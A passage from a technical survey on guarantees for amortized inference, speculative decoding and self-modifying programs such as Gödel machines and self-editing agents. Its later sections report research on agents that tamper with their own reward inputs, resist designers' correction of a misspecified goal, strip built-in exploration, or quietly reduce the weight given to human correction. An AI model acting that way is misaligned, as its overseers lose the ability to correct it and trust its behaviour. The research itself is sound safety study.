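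The weakness is the factor $Z(y)$, which makes the training loss insensitive to errors on datasets the simulator rarely produces. Suppose a simulator draws a coin's bias uniformly between 0.4 and 0.6 and tosses the coin 100 times. It would produce exactly 90 heads less than once in a trillion runs. If a user observes 90 heads, the exact posterior still exists and puts the bias just below 0.6, and a Metropolis chain would converge to it. But a network could return almost any distribution for this dataset without a noticeable change in its training loss. Where $Z(y)$ is exactly zero, the loss places no constraint on the network.

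The average is also a loose guarantee for datasets that the simulator does produce. If the average divergence is 0.01, at most a tenth of simulated datasets can have a divergence above 0.1. But a divergence of 0.1 still allows the probability of an event to be wrong by as much as 22 percentage points. The average divergence also can't be calculated from the training loss alone, because the loss includes $H(y)$, which is usually unknown.

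Users can check calibration by simulating new datasets and counting how often the network's intervals contain the true parameter, but a network that ignored the data and always returned the prior would pass.

### Three sources of error

In practice, a trained network does not reach the minimum of $J$, for three reasons. First, the network may be able to output only a limited family of distributions. For example, a network that can only output a bell curve cannot match a posterior with two peaks. Second, training is limited, because the designer has finitely many simulations and the optimizer may stop at poor weights. Third, one network must handle every dataset, and the weights that work best overall may not be the best for any particular dataset. Researchers call the loss from this sharing the amortization gap.

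Cremer, Li and Duvenaud (2018), in *Inference Suboptimality in Variational Autoencoders*, separated the first source from the others. A variational autoencoder describes each image by a few hidden numbers, and an inference network estimates their posterior from the image. Let $q^*$ be the best distribution in the family for one image, which they found by optimizing for that image alone. Then

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q\|\pi) = \underbrace{D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q^*\|\pi)}_{\text{approximation gap}} + \underbrace{D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q\|\pi) - D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q^*\|\pi)}_{\text{amortization gap}}$$

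(The divergence here runs in the opposite direction from the one in $J$, as is usual for these models.) With a simple Gaussian family, the two gaps were about equal on handwritten digits, at 1.43 and 1.34 nats, the natural-logarithm unit of information. On a simplified set of photographs, the amortization gap was much larger than the other gap, at 37.47 nats compared with 14.75. Enlarging the network reduced the amortization gap on pictures of clothing from 4.22 to 3.09 nats. Cremer and colleagues compared $q^*$ with the network as trained, so their amortization gap includes any error that more training could have removed.

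For some models, no inference network, however large, can match the accuracy of fitting a separate distribution to each hidden variable. Margossian and Blei (2023), in *Amortized Variational Inference*, study networks that take one observation and return the approximate posterior of the hidden variable behind it. Such a network can match the separate fits when each observation depends only on its own hidden variable and on shared parameters. It generally cannot in a hidden Markov model, where each hidden state depends on the previous one. For example, if the hidden state is whether a patient is ill and the observation is whether they cough, the network must give the same answer for an isolated cough as for a cough in the middle of a week of coughing, although the answers should differ. Adding the previous observation to the input solves the problem for some time series, but Margossian and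 Blei show that this kind of extension does not solve it for the hidden Markov model.

Information can also be lost inside the network. Neural processes encode each data point, average the encodings, and make predictions from that average. *Three Costs of Amortizing Gaussian Process Inference with Neural Processes* (Young, 2026) compares a class of them with Gaussian processes, whose posteriors have exact formulas. The exact posterior variance in Young's model depends on the sum of squared features, which an average of features does not determine. For example, two measurements with features 0 and 0 have the same average as two with features 1 and −1, but with unit noise the exact variance is 1 for the first pair and 1/3 for the second. A network that receives only the average must give both pairs the same variance.

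In the one-dimensional case, Young calculates that this loses about $1/(8n)$ nats for $n$ data points. Averaging products of features as well removes most of the loss. A mismatch in variance is harder to fix. A Gaussian process's variance depends only on where the measurements were taken, while the network's variance also depends on the measured values. Young's bound on the resulting error has a part that does not shrink as $n$ grows. The recommended remedy is to predict the variance from the locations alone.

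### How many simulations are enough

Accuracy theorems for neural posterior estimation need something stronger than a small average loss. Frazier, Kelly and colleagues (2024), in *The Statistical Accuracy of Neural Posterior and Likelihood Estimation*, consider a network that receives summary statistics of $n$ observations, such as means and variances, and trains on $N$ simulated datasets. As $n$ grows, the observed summaries settle at some value $b_0$. Besides regularity conditions, their main theorem has two central requirements:

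- *Compatibility.* For some parameter value, the model must produce summaries close to $b_0$.
- *Accuracy at $b_0$.* The expected divergence between the exact posterior and the network's output there must be at most $\gamma_N^2$, where $\gamma_N$ shrinks to zero as $N$ grows.

The learned posterior then concentrates on parameters that reproduce $b_0$, at a rate set by $\gamma_N$ or by ordinary statistical learning from $n$ observations, whichever is slower. If $\gamma_N$ shrinks faster than $1/\sqrt n$ (for typical summaries) and the exact posterior becomes Gaussian and calibrated, the network's output does too.

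The accuracy condition applies at the point where the real data end up, but training controls only the average error over simulated data. *AIM* (2026) proves a similar consistency theorem for models of transitions between states, also assuming that the error vanishes along the observed summaries. To turn their condition into a number of simulations, Frazier and colleagues assume that the network learns as fast as the best possible method for posteriors of a given smoothness. They know of no proof that the usual networks do this. With 5 parameters, 10 summaries, 1,000 observations and a fairly smooth posterior, the formula gives about 178,000 simulations, ignoring constants and a logarithmic factor. They cite good results from about 10,000 simulations, though in experiments with fewer observations.

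They also tested a model of impurities in steel with 1,000 observations. With 1,000 simulations, the network's 80 per cent intervals contained the true rate of impurities in 97 per cent of repeated runs, so they were much too wide. With a million simulations the figure was 80 per cent. (Experiments on other problems have found the opposite error, overconfidence.)

More simulations do not help when compatibility fails. Frazier and colleagues show this with a time series model,

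$$y_t = \epsilon_t + \theta_1\epsilon_{t-1} + \theta_2\epsilon_{t-2}$$

where the $\epsilon_t$ are independent noise terms with variance 1. The variance of $y_t$ is $1+\theta_1^2+\theta_2^2$, so it cannot be below 1, although a sample variance can be slightly lower by chance. When they set the observed variance to 0.99, the network's posterior moved closer to the exact one as $N$ increased. At 0.01, increasing $N$ gave no improvement, because almost none of the additional simulations resembled the data.

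### When more data help a prior-data fitted network

A user can give a prior-data fitted network more rows than it received in training. *Statistical Foundations of Prior-Data Fitted Networks* (Nagler, 2023) examines whether the network's predictions should then improve. Exact Bayesian predictions do improve under suitable conditions. As the number of rows $n$ grows, they approach the best approximation to the truth that the prior allows, though this can be slow and may not happen if the prior is badly chosen. *Frequentist Consistency of Prior-Data Fitted Networks for Causal Inference* (2026) describes how a prior that differs from the real process can bias estimates of a treatment's effect.

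Nagler treats the trained network as a fixed function of the dataset's rows, because Nagler's theorem about exact prediction does not apply to a network that only approximates Bayesian prediction at the dataset sizes used in training. The network's error then has two parts. Variance is how much the prediction changes from one random dataset to another, and bias is the error that remains after averaging over datasets.

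The variance disappears if each row's influence fades quickly enough as the number of rows grows. Suppose replacing one of the $n$ rows changes the prediction by at most $Ln^{-\alpha}$. With high probability, the prediction stays within a constant multiple of $n^{1/2-\alpha}$ of its average, which goes to zero if $\alpha>1/2$. Nagler proves that this distance shrinks like $n^{-1/2}$ for any one-layer transformer with bounded inputs and weights. So the predictions of such a transformer become more stable with more rows, even if it is badly trained.

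Nagler shows that for bias to vanish across a rich class of problems, the prediction must eventually depend only on rows close to the query, the row being predicted. A predictor much simpler than a transformer, which averages the labels of all rows within 0.5 of the query, fails this condition. If the true probability of a positive label is $x^2$ and the rows are spread evenly, its prediction at $x=0$ settles at about 0.083, although the correct answer is 0. More rows make the prediction vary less but do not reduce this bias. A transformer's attention gives similar rows more weight but never gives distant rows a weight of exactly zero, so there is no general reason to expect its bias to vanish.

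Nagler tested this on an early version of TabPFN, trained on tables of up to 1,023 rows, using simulated data with five features. The variance fell in proportion to $1/n$, but the squared bias stopped falling at about 1,000 rows. When Nagler passed the network only the rows nearest to each query, the bias kept falling, but the variance was slightly higher.

Hülskamp and colleagues extend the theory to a network whose real tasks differ from its training prior. They split the real tasks into a share $\lambda$ that the prior could generate and a remainder that it could not. Better pretraining directly reduces only the network's distance from exact Bayesian prediction under the training prior, a term weighted by $\lambda$. For the remaining tasks, the prior defines no exact prediction to compare with. The network may do well or badly on them, and the size of the corresponding terms is still an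 open question.

They also found that the error from pretraining on a finite number of datasets fell roughly in inverse proportion to that number. But beyond about 10,000 datasets, the share of test rows on which two separately trained copies of a small network chose different classes fell only from 9.1 to 7.6 per cent.

Even outside the prior, the expected log loss of the copies' averaged prediction is never worse than the average loss of the individual copies. If two networks give the correct label probabilities of 0.9 and 0.5, their mean loss is about 0.40, while the averaged prediction of 0.7 has a loss of about 0.36. But agreement between copies is weaker evidence than it might seem, because they can all share the same error.

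### Exact correction of a learned proposal

A designer can avoid trusting the network by using it only to propose values, while a fixed rule corrects them against the target distribution. This resembles the safeguards for learned optimizers. For example, if an unknown quantity is equally likely to be A or B under the true posterior, but the network outputs 0.7 for A and 0.3 for B, the rule corrects for the network's bias toward A.

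*Importance weighting* keeps every proposal but counts some more than others. Each value $\theta_i$ drawn from the network gets the weight

$$w_i = \frac{\ell(\theta_i,y)\,\pi_0(\theta_i)}{q(\theta_i\mid y)}$$

and dividing by the sum of the weights cancels the unknown $Z(y)$. In the example, the weights are in the ratio $0.5/0.7$ to $0.5/0.3$. Out of 1,000 proposals, about 700 will be A and 300 will be B, and the two groups end up with equal total weight. As the number of proposals grows, weighted averages converge to the true posterior averages, provided that the network gives some probability to everything the posterior does.

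A finite sample can still be badly wrong. If the network gives a probability of one in a million to a region that contains half of the posterior, 10,000 proposals will all miss that region about 99 per cent of the time. Cremer and colleagues note that the variance of the weights, a common indicator of accuracy, is unreliable in this case. Diagnostics such as Pareto-smoothed importance sampling also rely on the values drawn.

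*The Metropolis step* uses the same ratio to decide whether to move. From $\theta$, the chain accepts a proposal $\theta'$ with probability

$$\min\left(1,\ \frac{\ell(\theta',y)\,\pi_0(\theta')\,q(\theta\mid y)}{\ell(\theta,y)\,\pi_0(\theta)\,q(\theta'\mid y)}\right)$$

In the example, a chain at A always accepts a move to B, and a chain at B accepts a move to A with probability 3/7. Imagine many chains, half of them at each value. A fraction $0.5\times0.3=0.15$ of them moves from A to B, and $0.5\times0.7\times3/7=0.15$ moves back, so the even split persists. The same balance holds for any proposal distribution, because the flow in either direction is $\min\big(\pi(\theta)q(\theta'),\,\pi(\theta')q(\theta)\big)$, omitting the dependence on $y$. This proof assumes the network stays fixed during the run. If a designer retrains it on the chain's history, the method needs a separate proof.

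*Speculative sampling* applies the idea to language models, which produce text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. A small draft model proposes several tokens, and a large target model scores them all in one pass. Let $q(x)$ be the draft model's probability for a token and $p(x)$ the target model's. The algorithm accepts a proposed token with probability $\min(1, p(x)/q(x))$. If it rejects the token, it draws a replacement with probability proportional to $\max(0, p(x)-q(x))$ and discards the rest of the draft.

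With draft probabilities $(0.7, 0.3)$ and target probabilities $(0.5, 0.5)$, the calculation is as follows:

1. The draft proposes A with probability 0.7, and the algorithm accepts it with probability $0.5/0.7$. Accepted A's therefore have probability 0.5.
2. The draft proposes B with probability 0.3, and the algorithm always accepts it. Accepted B's have probability 0.3.
3. The remaining probability, 0.2, is the chance of rejection. The differences $p-q$ are $-0.2$ for A and $0.2$ for B, so the replacement is always B.

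In total, A has probability 0.5 and B has $0.3+0.2=0.5$, as the target requires. *Fast Inference from Transformers via Speculative Decoding* (2022) proves the general case by adding two contributions to each token's probability. Acceptance contributes $\min(p(x),q(x))$ and replacement contributes $p(x)-\min(p(x),q(x))$, which add up to $p(x)$. Unlike the Metropolis step, this method samples exactly from the target without a long run, because the target's probabilities are already normalized and the algorithm can compute exactly the probability that acceptance leaves out.

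A worse draft model only slows the process. With draft probabilities of $(0.99, 0.01)$, the acceptance rate in the example falls from 80 to 51 per cent, but the output probabilities are still $(0.5, 0.5)$. In *Accelerating Large Language Model Decoding with Speculative Sampling*, Chen, Borgeaud and colleagues (2023) paired a 4-billion-parameter draft model with Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter target model. Generation became 2 to 2.5 times faster, with similar scores on summarization and programming tests.

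All three corrections require evaluating the target, at least up to a constant. For many scientific simulators, nobody can compute the likelihood, which is a main reason for using neural posterior estimation. Hülskamp and colleagues likewise describe exact prediction as intractable under the priors of current tabular networks. In these cases, users have only the average-case guarantee.

Even where a correction is available, the software has to implement it faithfully. Some faster variants deliberately relax the acceptance rule, and *VIA-SD* (2026) notes that they recover the target distribution when their parameters are at the standard setting. Rounding can also change the output. In *Evaluating Losslessness in Speculative Decoding Under Finite-Precision Inference*, Koziev, Sinev and Oseledets (2026) tested a system designed to reproduce its reference model's output exactly. With 16-bit arithmetic,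 only 45 per cent of its responses to 1,190 prompts matched. A mismatch does not necessarily mean that the algorithm is wrong, since a rounding error can decide between two almost equally likely tokens and so change the rest of the text.

This makes it hard to test decoding systems found by automated search. *SpecPilot* (2026), which runs such a search, explains that requiring identical text would reject correct systems, while task scores can miss faulty ones. For example, a system that checks drafts with a low-precision copy of the target model can change tokens even when the target clearly favored one token. SpecPilot therefore compares every token statistically with the output of a standard implementation.

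## Proofs about programs that rewrite themselves

### The Gödel machine

A learned optimizer stays fixed after meta-training, so a theorem about it describes a single function. When a program rewrites itself, the rewritten program chooses the next rewrite. In *Gödel Machines*, Schmidhuber (2003) proposed that the program should prove that each rewrite is worth making before it makes it.

The machine starts with two pieces of software. A problem solver, which can be any ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm, deals with the environment, while a proof searcher looks for rewrites. The usual goal is the expected sum of rewards $r$ from the present until the end of the machine's life at time $T$:

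$$u(s,\mathrm{Env}) = \mathbb{E}_\mu\left[\sum_{\tau=\text{now}}^{T} r(\tau)\ \Big|\ s,\mathrm{Env}\right]$$

Here $s$ is the full contents of the machine's memory, $\mathrm{Env}$ is the state of the environment, and $\mu$ is the probability distribution that the environment follows. The designers supply axioms, which cover:

- how each hardware instruction changes the memory
- the rewards, and the costs of actions and computation
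- whatever the designers know about the environment, such as a set of distributions that contains $\mu$
- arithmetic and probability theory
- the initial contents of the memory, including the machine's own code
- the utility function $u$.

The machine then repeats these steps:

1. The proof searcher runs a small program, called a proof technique, for a limited time. The technique can extend a proof only through fixed instructions, such as appending an axiom or applying an inference rule to two earlier lines, so it cannot write down an invalid step.
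2. The technique also writes a candidate rewrite into a reserved part of the memory.
3. A checking instruction tests whether the last line of the proof is a "target theorem", which has the form

$$u(\text{switch at time } t_1) > u(\text{do not switch at time } t_1)$$

4. If it is, and $t_1$ has not yet passed, the machine runs the candidate, which may overwrite the problem solver, the proof searcher or both. Otherwise the search continues.

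The right-hand side of the inequality is the value of keeping a program that continues to search for rewrites. Suppose a candidate would raise expected reward from 100 to 110, but a little more searching would find one worth 120, even after accounting for the delay. The target theorem for the first candidate is false, so the machine keeps searching. Schmidhuber proves that, if the axioms are consistent, every rewrite the machine makes is "globally optimal", meaning that switching now has a higher utility than waiting for a later alternative. The rewrite need not be the best program that exists, and if the axioms describe the environment wrongly, a valid proof can lead to a harmful rewrite.

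In practice, almost no useful rewrite has a proof that anyone could find. One reason is Gödel's incompleteness theorem. Any consistent set of axioms that includes arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable, so the machine must ignore some good rewrites. Schmidhuber considers this a minor restriction, since humans could not prove those rewrites useful either. The lack of a good enough model of the world is a bigger problem. If a robot were considering a new optimizer for its vision network, the target theorem would have to compare the robot's expected rewards over the rest of its life under the old and new optimizers. For ordinary neural networks, the available theorems establish little more than that the gradient goes to zero. Wu, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Gödel Machines*, also argue that the difficulty is obtaining the model and the proof for changes to complex learning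 systems.

The search is also slow. Schmidhuber's searcher gives each proof technique a share of the time that shrinks exponentially with the technique's length. If there are 10 possible instructions and the right technique is 20 instructions long, its share is $10^{-20}$. If that technique takes 1,000 steps to run, the search needs roughly $10^{23}$ steps, or about three million years at a billion steps per second. The searcher still has the optimal order of complexity, because this factor does not grow with the difficulty of the task.

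Some rewrites are easy to prove useful. If a change doubles the speed of a subroutine in the proof searcher and takes negligible time to make, the machine can prove that it is worthwhile without calculating either utility. It is rarely that easy to prove that one learning method should replace another, so newer systems such as the Darwin Gödel Machine and AIDE² test their rewrites instead. A test usually measures how well the new version performs now, whereas a target theorem also takes account of the rewrites that version will make later. In *Huxley-Gödel Machine*, Wang, Piękos and colleagues identify a mismatch between coding agents' benchmark scores and their potential for further self-improvement.

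### The Löbian obstacle

Another difficulty appears when the new program will itself act on proofs. Consider an agent that takes an action only after proving, in some formal theory $T$, that the action is safe. It could build a faster successor that follows the same rule and uses the same theory. To approve the successor, the agent has to prove that everything the successor will do is safe. By reading the successor's code, it can prove that the successor takes an action $b$ only if $T$ proves that $b$ is safe. The remaining step is

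$$\text{if } T \text{ proves that } b \text{ is safe, then } b \text{ is safe.}$$

Löb's theorem (1955) implies that $T$ can prove "if $T$ proves that $b$ is safe, then $b$ is safe" only if it can already prove that $b$ is safe. If $T$ could prove this statement for every action, it would therefore prove that every action is safe, including the dangerous ones. The agent could still approve actions one at a time by proving each of them safe, but the successor was meant to take over that work.

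*Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI* (Yudkowsky and Herreshoff, 2013) named this the Löbian obstacle. The paper calls agents "tiling" if they approve the construction of highly similar agents with similar goals, so that the pattern repeats. A Gödel machine faces the same obstacle whenever the value of a switch depends on the new program's later proofs being correct. Schmidhuber's optimality theorem assumes that the axioms are consistent, which the machine cannot prove from those axioms.

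Simply letting the agent assume that its successor's proofs are correct causes a different problem. Suppose an agent must make sure that someone eventually presses a button, and it can either press the button now or leave this to its successor. The agent reasons that the successor will act only after proving that the button gets pressed, so there is no need to press it now. Every later version reasons the same way, so nobody ever presses the button. *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence* (Fallenstein and Soares, 2014) describes the general dilemma. If the agent's reasoning about its successors is too powerful, it becomes inconsistent and may approve obviously bad changes, but if it is too weak, the agent cannot approve even obviously good ones.

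One partial answer is to use a sequence of theories. Let $T_0$ be ordinary arithmetic, and let each $T_{k+1}$ add to $T_k$ the assumption that whatever $T_k$ proves is true. An agent that reasons in $T_{10}$ can then approve a successor that reasons in $T_9$, but each version can prove less than the one before, and after ten rewrites there is no weaker theory in the sequence for another successor to use.

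Yudkowsky and Herreshoff avoid this countdown by adding a symbol $\kappa$ for an unspecified number. In their theory, anything provable about $\kappa$ counts as true of $\kappa-1$. Because $\kappa$ has no fixed value, the agent and all its successors can use the same theory. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff regard this as a technical fix that only partly resolves the underlying puzzle, and they leave open how a self-modifying agent should make decisions when outcomes are uncertain.

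A third option is to let the agent approve any successor that keeps the same theory and rule, without proving that the rule leads to safe actions. However, any mistake in the theory would pass to every later version, and no version could improve the theory.

### When an agent can change its own goal

A target theorem shows only that a rewrite is good according to $u$, but some rewrites could change $u$ itself. *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (Ring and Orseau, 2011) studies idealized agents that can alter their own inputs through a "delusion box". The environment can also read and overwrite the agent's code. The box undermines the goals of three of the four kinds of agent in the paper. A reinforcement learning agent, for instance, can use it to feed itself the maximum reward, and then acts only to keep its code intact. Only an agent that seeks knowledge behaves as intended, because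 it learns nothing from inputs it controls.

*Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) separates this tampering with inputs from changes to the goal. In their model, with each action the agent both does something in the world and chooses the policy or utility function it will have at the next step. In their example, an agent plays chess through a text interface and receives rewards between 0 and 1. A bug in the interface lets the agent replace its utility function with one that always returns 1. Whether it does so depends on how it calculates the value of the future.

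Suppose that good play earns an average of 0.5 per step, that an agent with no reason to win earns 0.1, and that each later step counts for 0.9 times as much as the one before. The agent can make a good move now and change its utility function at the same time. The three kinds of agent that Everitt and colleagues define would value the options as follows:

| Agent | Utility function used to judge the future | Policy assumed to choose future moves | Value of keeping the goal | Value of changing it |
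|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | The one it will have then | The present one | 5 | 10 |
| Ignorant | The present one | The present one | 5 | 5 |
| Realistic | The present one | The one it will have then | 5 | 1.4 |

The hedonistic agent changes its goal, because 10 is the highest value possible. Everitt and colleagues prove that this change is always optimal for this kind of agent. The ignorant agent predicts that its present policy will keep choosing the moves whatever it does to itself. It is therefore indifferent to the change and may damage itself by accident. The realistic agent keeps its goal because it predicts that, if the goal changed, its later self would stop trying to win.

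The theorem shows that if a realistic agent's first policy is optimal under the original utility function $u_1$, then every later policy it adopts also acts optimally under $u_1$. At each step, if the agent chose a next policy that did worse by $u_1$ after some observation, it could have scored higher by keeping its present policy, so the choice was not optimal. Hibbard had earlier shown only that some optimal policy leaves itself unmodified. The new theorem covers every optimal policy, however the agent breaks ties, and does not require the utility function to punish self-modification. A Gödel machine is realistic in this sense because its target theorem uses the current $u$ and accounts for what the new program would do.

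The theorem assumes that the agent plans perfectly and knows exactly what each modification would do to it. It also assumes that the agent's beliefs about the world, and the utility functions it can choose, do not depend on past modifications. A trained neural network may not maximize any explicit utility function, so the result is little help in predicting how one would behave. Even a realistic agent may tamper with the chess program to make it report wins, because that changes the agent's inputs without changing its utility function.

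Goal preservation can also be a problem for the designers. If they specified $u_1$ wrongly, a realistic agent will resist their attempts to correct it. If they let $u_1$ change so that the agent could learn its goal over time, the agent will prefer to modify itself to stop learning. Everitt and colleagues add that the agent may remove exploration that its designers built in, because trying unfamiliar actions usually lowers expected utility.

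### Keeping the ability to learn

An agent can keep its goal and still make itself worse at learning. Wang, Dorchen and Jin (2025), in *On the Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents*, ask when a learner that modifies itself keeps the guarantees of classical learning theory. They divide modifications into five types, which they call axes:

- *Algorithmic* changes affect the update rule, the step sizes or the stopping rule.
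- *Representational* changes affect which predictors the learner can express.
- *Architectural* changes affect how information flows, for example through a deeper network or a new tool.
- *Substrate* changes affect the machine and memory that the learner runs on.
- *Metacognitive* changes affect how the learner chooses and approves its other modifications.

The guarantee in question is distribution-free learnability. A family of predictors has this property if some learning method, given enough examples, will probably find a predictor almost as accurate as the best in the family, and if the same number of examples is enough whatever distribution the data come from. For yes-or-no predictions, this holds exactly when the family has a finite VC dimension, which is the size of the largest set of points for which every possible labelling matches some predictor in the family.

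A self-modifying learner can change its family of predictors, so Wang and colleagues combine every predictor it could reach through modifications its decision rule would accept into one set, the policy-reachable envelope. They prove that self-modification preserves distribution-free learnability if and only if this envelope has a finite VC dimension. Limiting the VC dimension of each family separately is not enough. A family with only one predictor has a VC dimension of zero, but a learner that could move between all such families could reach every predictor.

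Their main example is a learner that separates points on a line into two classes using the sign of a polynomial of degree $d$, a family with VC dimension $d+1$. Raising the degree can never worsen the best fit to the training data, because the new family contains the old one. If 20 training points are labeled by coin toss, a polynomial of degree 19 can match every label, yet it will be right only half the time on new points. If the learner raises the degree whenever this improves its score, each change looks justified by the evidence. A limit on the degree keeps the envelope's VC dimension bounded, but without one it can grow forever. Wang and colleagues call this mismatch between what the learner's score rewards and what learning requires the utility-learning tension.

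Wang and colleagues' proof that a learner will destroy its own learnability needs a stronger assumption, that the learner's score rewards extra capacity for its own sake. If the score measured only the fit to 20 fixed points, the degree would stop rising once the fit was perfect. The theorem is also about the worst case. They acknowledge that large neural networks often generalize much better than such bounds predict, so a learner that loses the guarantee may still learn well.

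To keep the guarantee, they propose a Two-Gate rule. Before seeing the validation data, the designer fixes a family of predictors whose VC dimension is at most $K$. The learner may accept a modification only if all its new predictors belong to this family, and only if the error on the validation data falls by enough:

$$\hat R_V(h_{\text{new}}) \le \hat R_V(h_{\text{old}}) - (2\varepsilon_V+\tau)$$

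Here $\hat R_V$ is the validation error, $h_{\text{old}}$ and $h_{\text{new}}$ are the predictors before and after the change, and $\tau$ is a margin. With high probability, the validation error of every predictor in the family is within $\varepsilon_V$ of its true error. The old and new errors can each be off by $\varepsilon_V$, so a measured drop of $2\varepsilon_V+\tau$ means the true error fell by at least $\tau$. The learner can reuse the same validation data for any number of modifications, because the bound covers the whole family at once. If the initial error is 30 per cent, the best possible is 10 per cent and $\tau$ is one percentage point, the learner can accept at most 20 modifications.

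The rule is stricter for larger $K$, because $\varepsilon_V$ is roughly $\sqrt{(K+\log(1/\delta_V))/n}$ for $n$ validation examples and failure probability $\delta_V$. With $K=10$, $\delta_V=0.05$ and 10,000 examples, $\varepsilon_V$ is about 3.6 percentage points (taking the unspecified constant as 1), so a modification must lower the measured error by more than 7 points. The VC dimension of a neural network usually grows at least in proportion to its number of weights. With $K$ at one million, the same precision would require about 770 million examples.

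A system can change its update rule without losing the learnability guarantee if the family of predictors stays the same and has a finite VC dimension, and training still finds a predictor with the lowest training error. Replacing Adam with a learned optimizer therefore does not threaten learnability by itself, but changing a network's depth or memory size might, because those choices change the family.

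The choice of optimizer still matters because, with too few examples, models that fit the training data equally well can differ on new data, as in the earlier two-weight example. A learner can also overfit its choice of update rule to limited evidence and do worse in the long run. A second theorem by Wang and colleagues covers training that stops short of the lowest error. It bounds the gap between training and true error by limiting the sum of the step sizes. But it assumes updates similar to stochastic gradient descent, with a schedule that does not depend on the particular training examples, so it usually would not cover a learned optimizer that computes its steps from the gradients.

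These guarantees all assume that the training and validation examples are independent draws from one fixed distribution (the i.i.d. assumption). An agent whose actions influence what data it sees will often violate this assumption. The agent must also be unable to edit the Two-Gate rule, since otherwise it could remove the limit on capacity. Wang and colleagues suggest requiring any change to the rule to preserve that limit, but they do not claim to solve the resulting regress, in which each safeguard needs another to protect it.

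A bounded envelope also does not ensure that people can still correct the agent. A learner that has shrunk its family to a single predictor satisfies the theorem, but no amount of feedback will change its answers. Wang, Dorchen and Jin (2026) take up this problem in *Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One*. Their simplest example is a learner that gradually reduces the weight its update rule gives to human correction while keeping the weight on task reward high. It keeps improving at its task, so tests of its current behaviour would not reveal the change.

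### Error budgets for accepting edits

Wu and colleagues replace the Gödel machine's proof with a statistical test. The system proposes an edit and freezes it, and the test then compares the edited version with the current one on fresh data. A single test of this kind is standard practice, but errors accumulate over a long series. Suppose a system proposes 100 edits, none of which has any effect, and each has a 5 per cent chance of passing its test by luck. If the tests are independent, the probability that at least one passes is

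$$1-0.95^{100}\approx 0.994$$

The remedy is to fix a total error budget $\delta$ and divide it among all the tests the system will ever run. One way is to give test number $k$ the error level

$$\alpha_k = \frac{\delta}{k(k+1)} = \delta\left(\frac1k-\frac1{k+1}\right)$$

These levels add up to at most $\delta$, however many tests there are, and the probability that the system ever accepts an edit that does not improve it is at most their sum. With $\delta=0.05$, the first test has a level of 0.025, the tenth about 0.00045 and the hundredth about 0.000005. The tests don't have to be independent, and each proposal may depend on everything that happened before. But each test must be valid given that history, and the system must count failed and interrupted tests too.

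An ordinary test is valid only if the number of observations is fixed in advance. A system that checks the result after every task and stops as soon as it looks good will make too many errors. Anytime-valid tests avoid this. A simple one works like a series of bets, starting with a wealth of 1. When the new version solves a task that the old one fails, the wealth is multiplied by 1.5, and in the opposite case by 0.5. Otherwise it stays the same. If the edit brings no improvement, the wealth does not grow on average, and by Ville's inequality the probability that it ever reaches $1/\alpha$ is at most $\alpha$. The system can therefore check after every task and accept the edit once the wealth reaches $1/\alpha_k$.

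In this example, an edit that never loses a comparison needs 10 wins to pass the first test, 19 to pass the tenth and 31 to pass the hundredth. Later tests are modestly harder for large improvements to pass, but the difference is greater for small ones. In a simulation by Wu and colleagues with at most 512 comparisons per test, an edit with a true gain of 0.1 passed 29 per cent of the time at the 5 per cent level, but under 5 per cent at the level of the tenth test. Even the best possible test would have accepted it less than 15 per cent of the time.

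If the amount of evidence per test never increases, improvement eventually stops. With 20 tasks per test, the wealth in the example can reach at most $1.5^{20}\approx3{,}325$. The thirteenth test requires 3,640, so from then on no edit can pass, however good. Wu and colleagues prove more generally that the expected number of accepted edits is finite if there is a fixed limit on how strongly one test's evidence can favour an edit.

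An experiment applied the method to a program for numerical integration that could change its own number of intervals. When the program accepted any edit that looked good on eight trial tasks, 76.5 per cent of runs included at least one edit that brought no improvement. With the error budget, none of the 2,000 runs did, and the final success rate rose from 75.8 to 77.7 per cent, but the program needed about nine times as many evaluations. Testing each edit at the 5 per cent level, with no overall budget, also produced no errors and needed fewer evaluations than the error budget.

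In another set of simulations, the budget cut the share of runs with an error from 3–4 per cent to about 0.2 per cent. Nearly all the avoided errors were edits with no effect rather than harmful ones, and the budgeted system scored lower because it rejected more good edits. These results confirm that the budget limits errors, but not that it produces better systems.

Wu and colleagues also ran the method on a real image classifier, but tested only two edits. The first lowered the learning rate and made the model 11.9 percentage points more accurate on 25,000 fresh draws, so the system adopted it. The second raised accuracy by 0.4 points on the development data but did not improve it on fresh draws, so the system rejected it. The system must not be able to edit the evaluator, the test data or the record of the budget, so the method does not allow it to rewrite its own verifier, as a Gödel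 machine can.

### Edits that change the tasks

Cai, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Theory of Reliable Self-Evolution for Agent Harnesses*, apply statistical tests to agents that edit their harness while the language model stays fixed. Such agents usually base their edits on tasks they failed, and an edit that fixes those can break tasks that used to work. Let $Z$ be the agent's current failure rate, $L$ the amount that changes on failed tasks add to its overall expected reward, and $D$ the average size of the change, in either direction, on tasks it already handled. Then

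$$\text{overall gain} \ge L-(1-Z)D$$

Suppose an agent fails 20 per cent of the time, and an edit's improvements on the failed tasks add 5 percentage points to the overall reward. If rewards on the other tasks change by an average of 4 points, the overall gain is at least $5-0.8\times4=1.8$ points. If they change by 7 points, the bound is negative and doesn't guarantee a gain. Cai and colleagues' acceptance rule requires a large enough $L$, a small enough $D$ and a positive bound after allowing for measurement error. They also call it a Two-Gate rule, but it doesn't limit capacity. If the total probability of measurement failures over all steps is small, the guaranteed gains from accepted edits add up.

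The rule has a performance ceiling because it counts the whole permitted change on previously successful tasks as a possible loss. For an agent that fails 5 per cent of the time, with a permitted change of 4 points and a total measurement error of 2 points, the ceiling is an expected reward of about 0.94. Above that, no edit can pass the rule, even a good one. Cai and colleagues show that a rule based on each edit's measured losses can allow improvement beyond this ceiling. Neither rule guarantees that the agent will keep finding good edits. Cai and colleagues construct a case in which the first update succeeds but the updated agent can never again produce an edit that meets the requirements.

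These results assume that the tasks come from the same distribution before and after an edit, although Cai and colleagues can subtract a penalty for drift if its size is known. In practice, an edit may change the tasks. For example, if an edit makes a customer service agent end conversations early, people may come back with different questions, and a test on the old questions would not measure performance on the new ones.

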